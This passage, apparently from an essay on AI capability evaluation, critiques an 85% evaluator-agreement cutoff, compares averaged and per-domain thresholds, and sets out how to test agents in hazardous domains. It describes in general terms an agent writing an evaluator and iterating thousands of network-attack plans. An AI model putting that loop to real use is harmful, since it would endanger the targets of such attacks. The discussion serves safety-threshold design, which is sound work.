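VeriEvolve required agent-written evaluators to reach 85% agreement with the human-written verifier in order to keep badly broken ones out of an experiment on search. The requirement measures evaluator quality, but it was not meant as a threshold for the capability.

The 0.85 cutoff applies to one evaluator at a time, so it doesn't measure how often an agent can write a good one, which is what a capability threshold concerns. The cutoff would be the same for an agent that needs fifty attempts to write a passing evaluator and for one that succeeds on every objective.

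It is also weak evidence about the single evaluator, because the file-management tasks had fewer than five test cases each on average. With five cases, four correct verdicts are only 80%, so an evaluator has to get all five right to pass. An evaluator that is right only 55% of the time would do that in about one attempt in twenty.

Passing didn't guarantee a useful search either, as the database tasks showed. The 85% cutoff also isn't linked to a decision about safeguards. A safety threshold would need to use the results after the search and give a reason, based on real-world outcomes at each level, for choosing 85% instead of 70% or 95%.

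### Why one average isn't enough

An average across domains can describe an agent that doesn't exist. The 18 successes in 30 tasks might come from three domains with ten objectives each:

| Domain | Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical constructions | 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| Software performance | 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| Laboratory protocols | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |

The average of 60% understates the agent's success rate in mathematics and overstates it in laboratory work. With a threshold of 65%, the developer would take no action on mathematical searches, even though the agent succeeded on every one. The average would also change if the tester added more mathematical tasks, without any change in the agent.

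A separate threshold for each domain avoids this but requires more tasks and creates more chances for a false alarm. If an agent's true rate were exactly at the threshold in ten domains, and each test had a 2.5% chance of wrongly placing the rate above it, at least one domain would trigger safeguards about 22% of the time. That is probably acceptable if the safeguards are logging and review. The developer could retest the domain with new tasks before taking a more burdensome step.

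Anthropic's policy lists energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself among the domains where automated research could be dangerous. For now, the company evaluates only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess and partly because it probably suits AI systems' current strengths. A low score in AI research would then suggest, but not prove, low scores elsewhere. A high score would provide little evidence about fields where each test requires a laboratory.

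The difference matters especially for hazardous planning. A computer can determine whether an attack on a simulated network gained access, so an agent could write an evaluator, test thousands of plans and keep improving them. A plan for a biological weapon can't be scored reliably this way, because whether it works depends on physical processes that a program can only partly predict. An agent's average score over both kinds of planning might fall below the threshold even though the agent was already dangerous at planning network attacks.

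A low score on the physical goals is also only conditionally reassuring, because the agent might lack laboratory results rather than skill, and a well-equipped group could supply those results. The threshold for such a domain should therefore specify which measurements the agent is assumed to have.

Testers can't safely measure success by carrying out dangerous plans. They could instead test the agent on harmless objectives from the same field, such as the stability of an industrial enzyme, and compare its results with existing laboratory results withheld from it. This is another proposal, and nobody knows how well performance on the harmless objective predicts performance on the dangerous one. The margin should therefore be wider, and specialists in the field should help set it.
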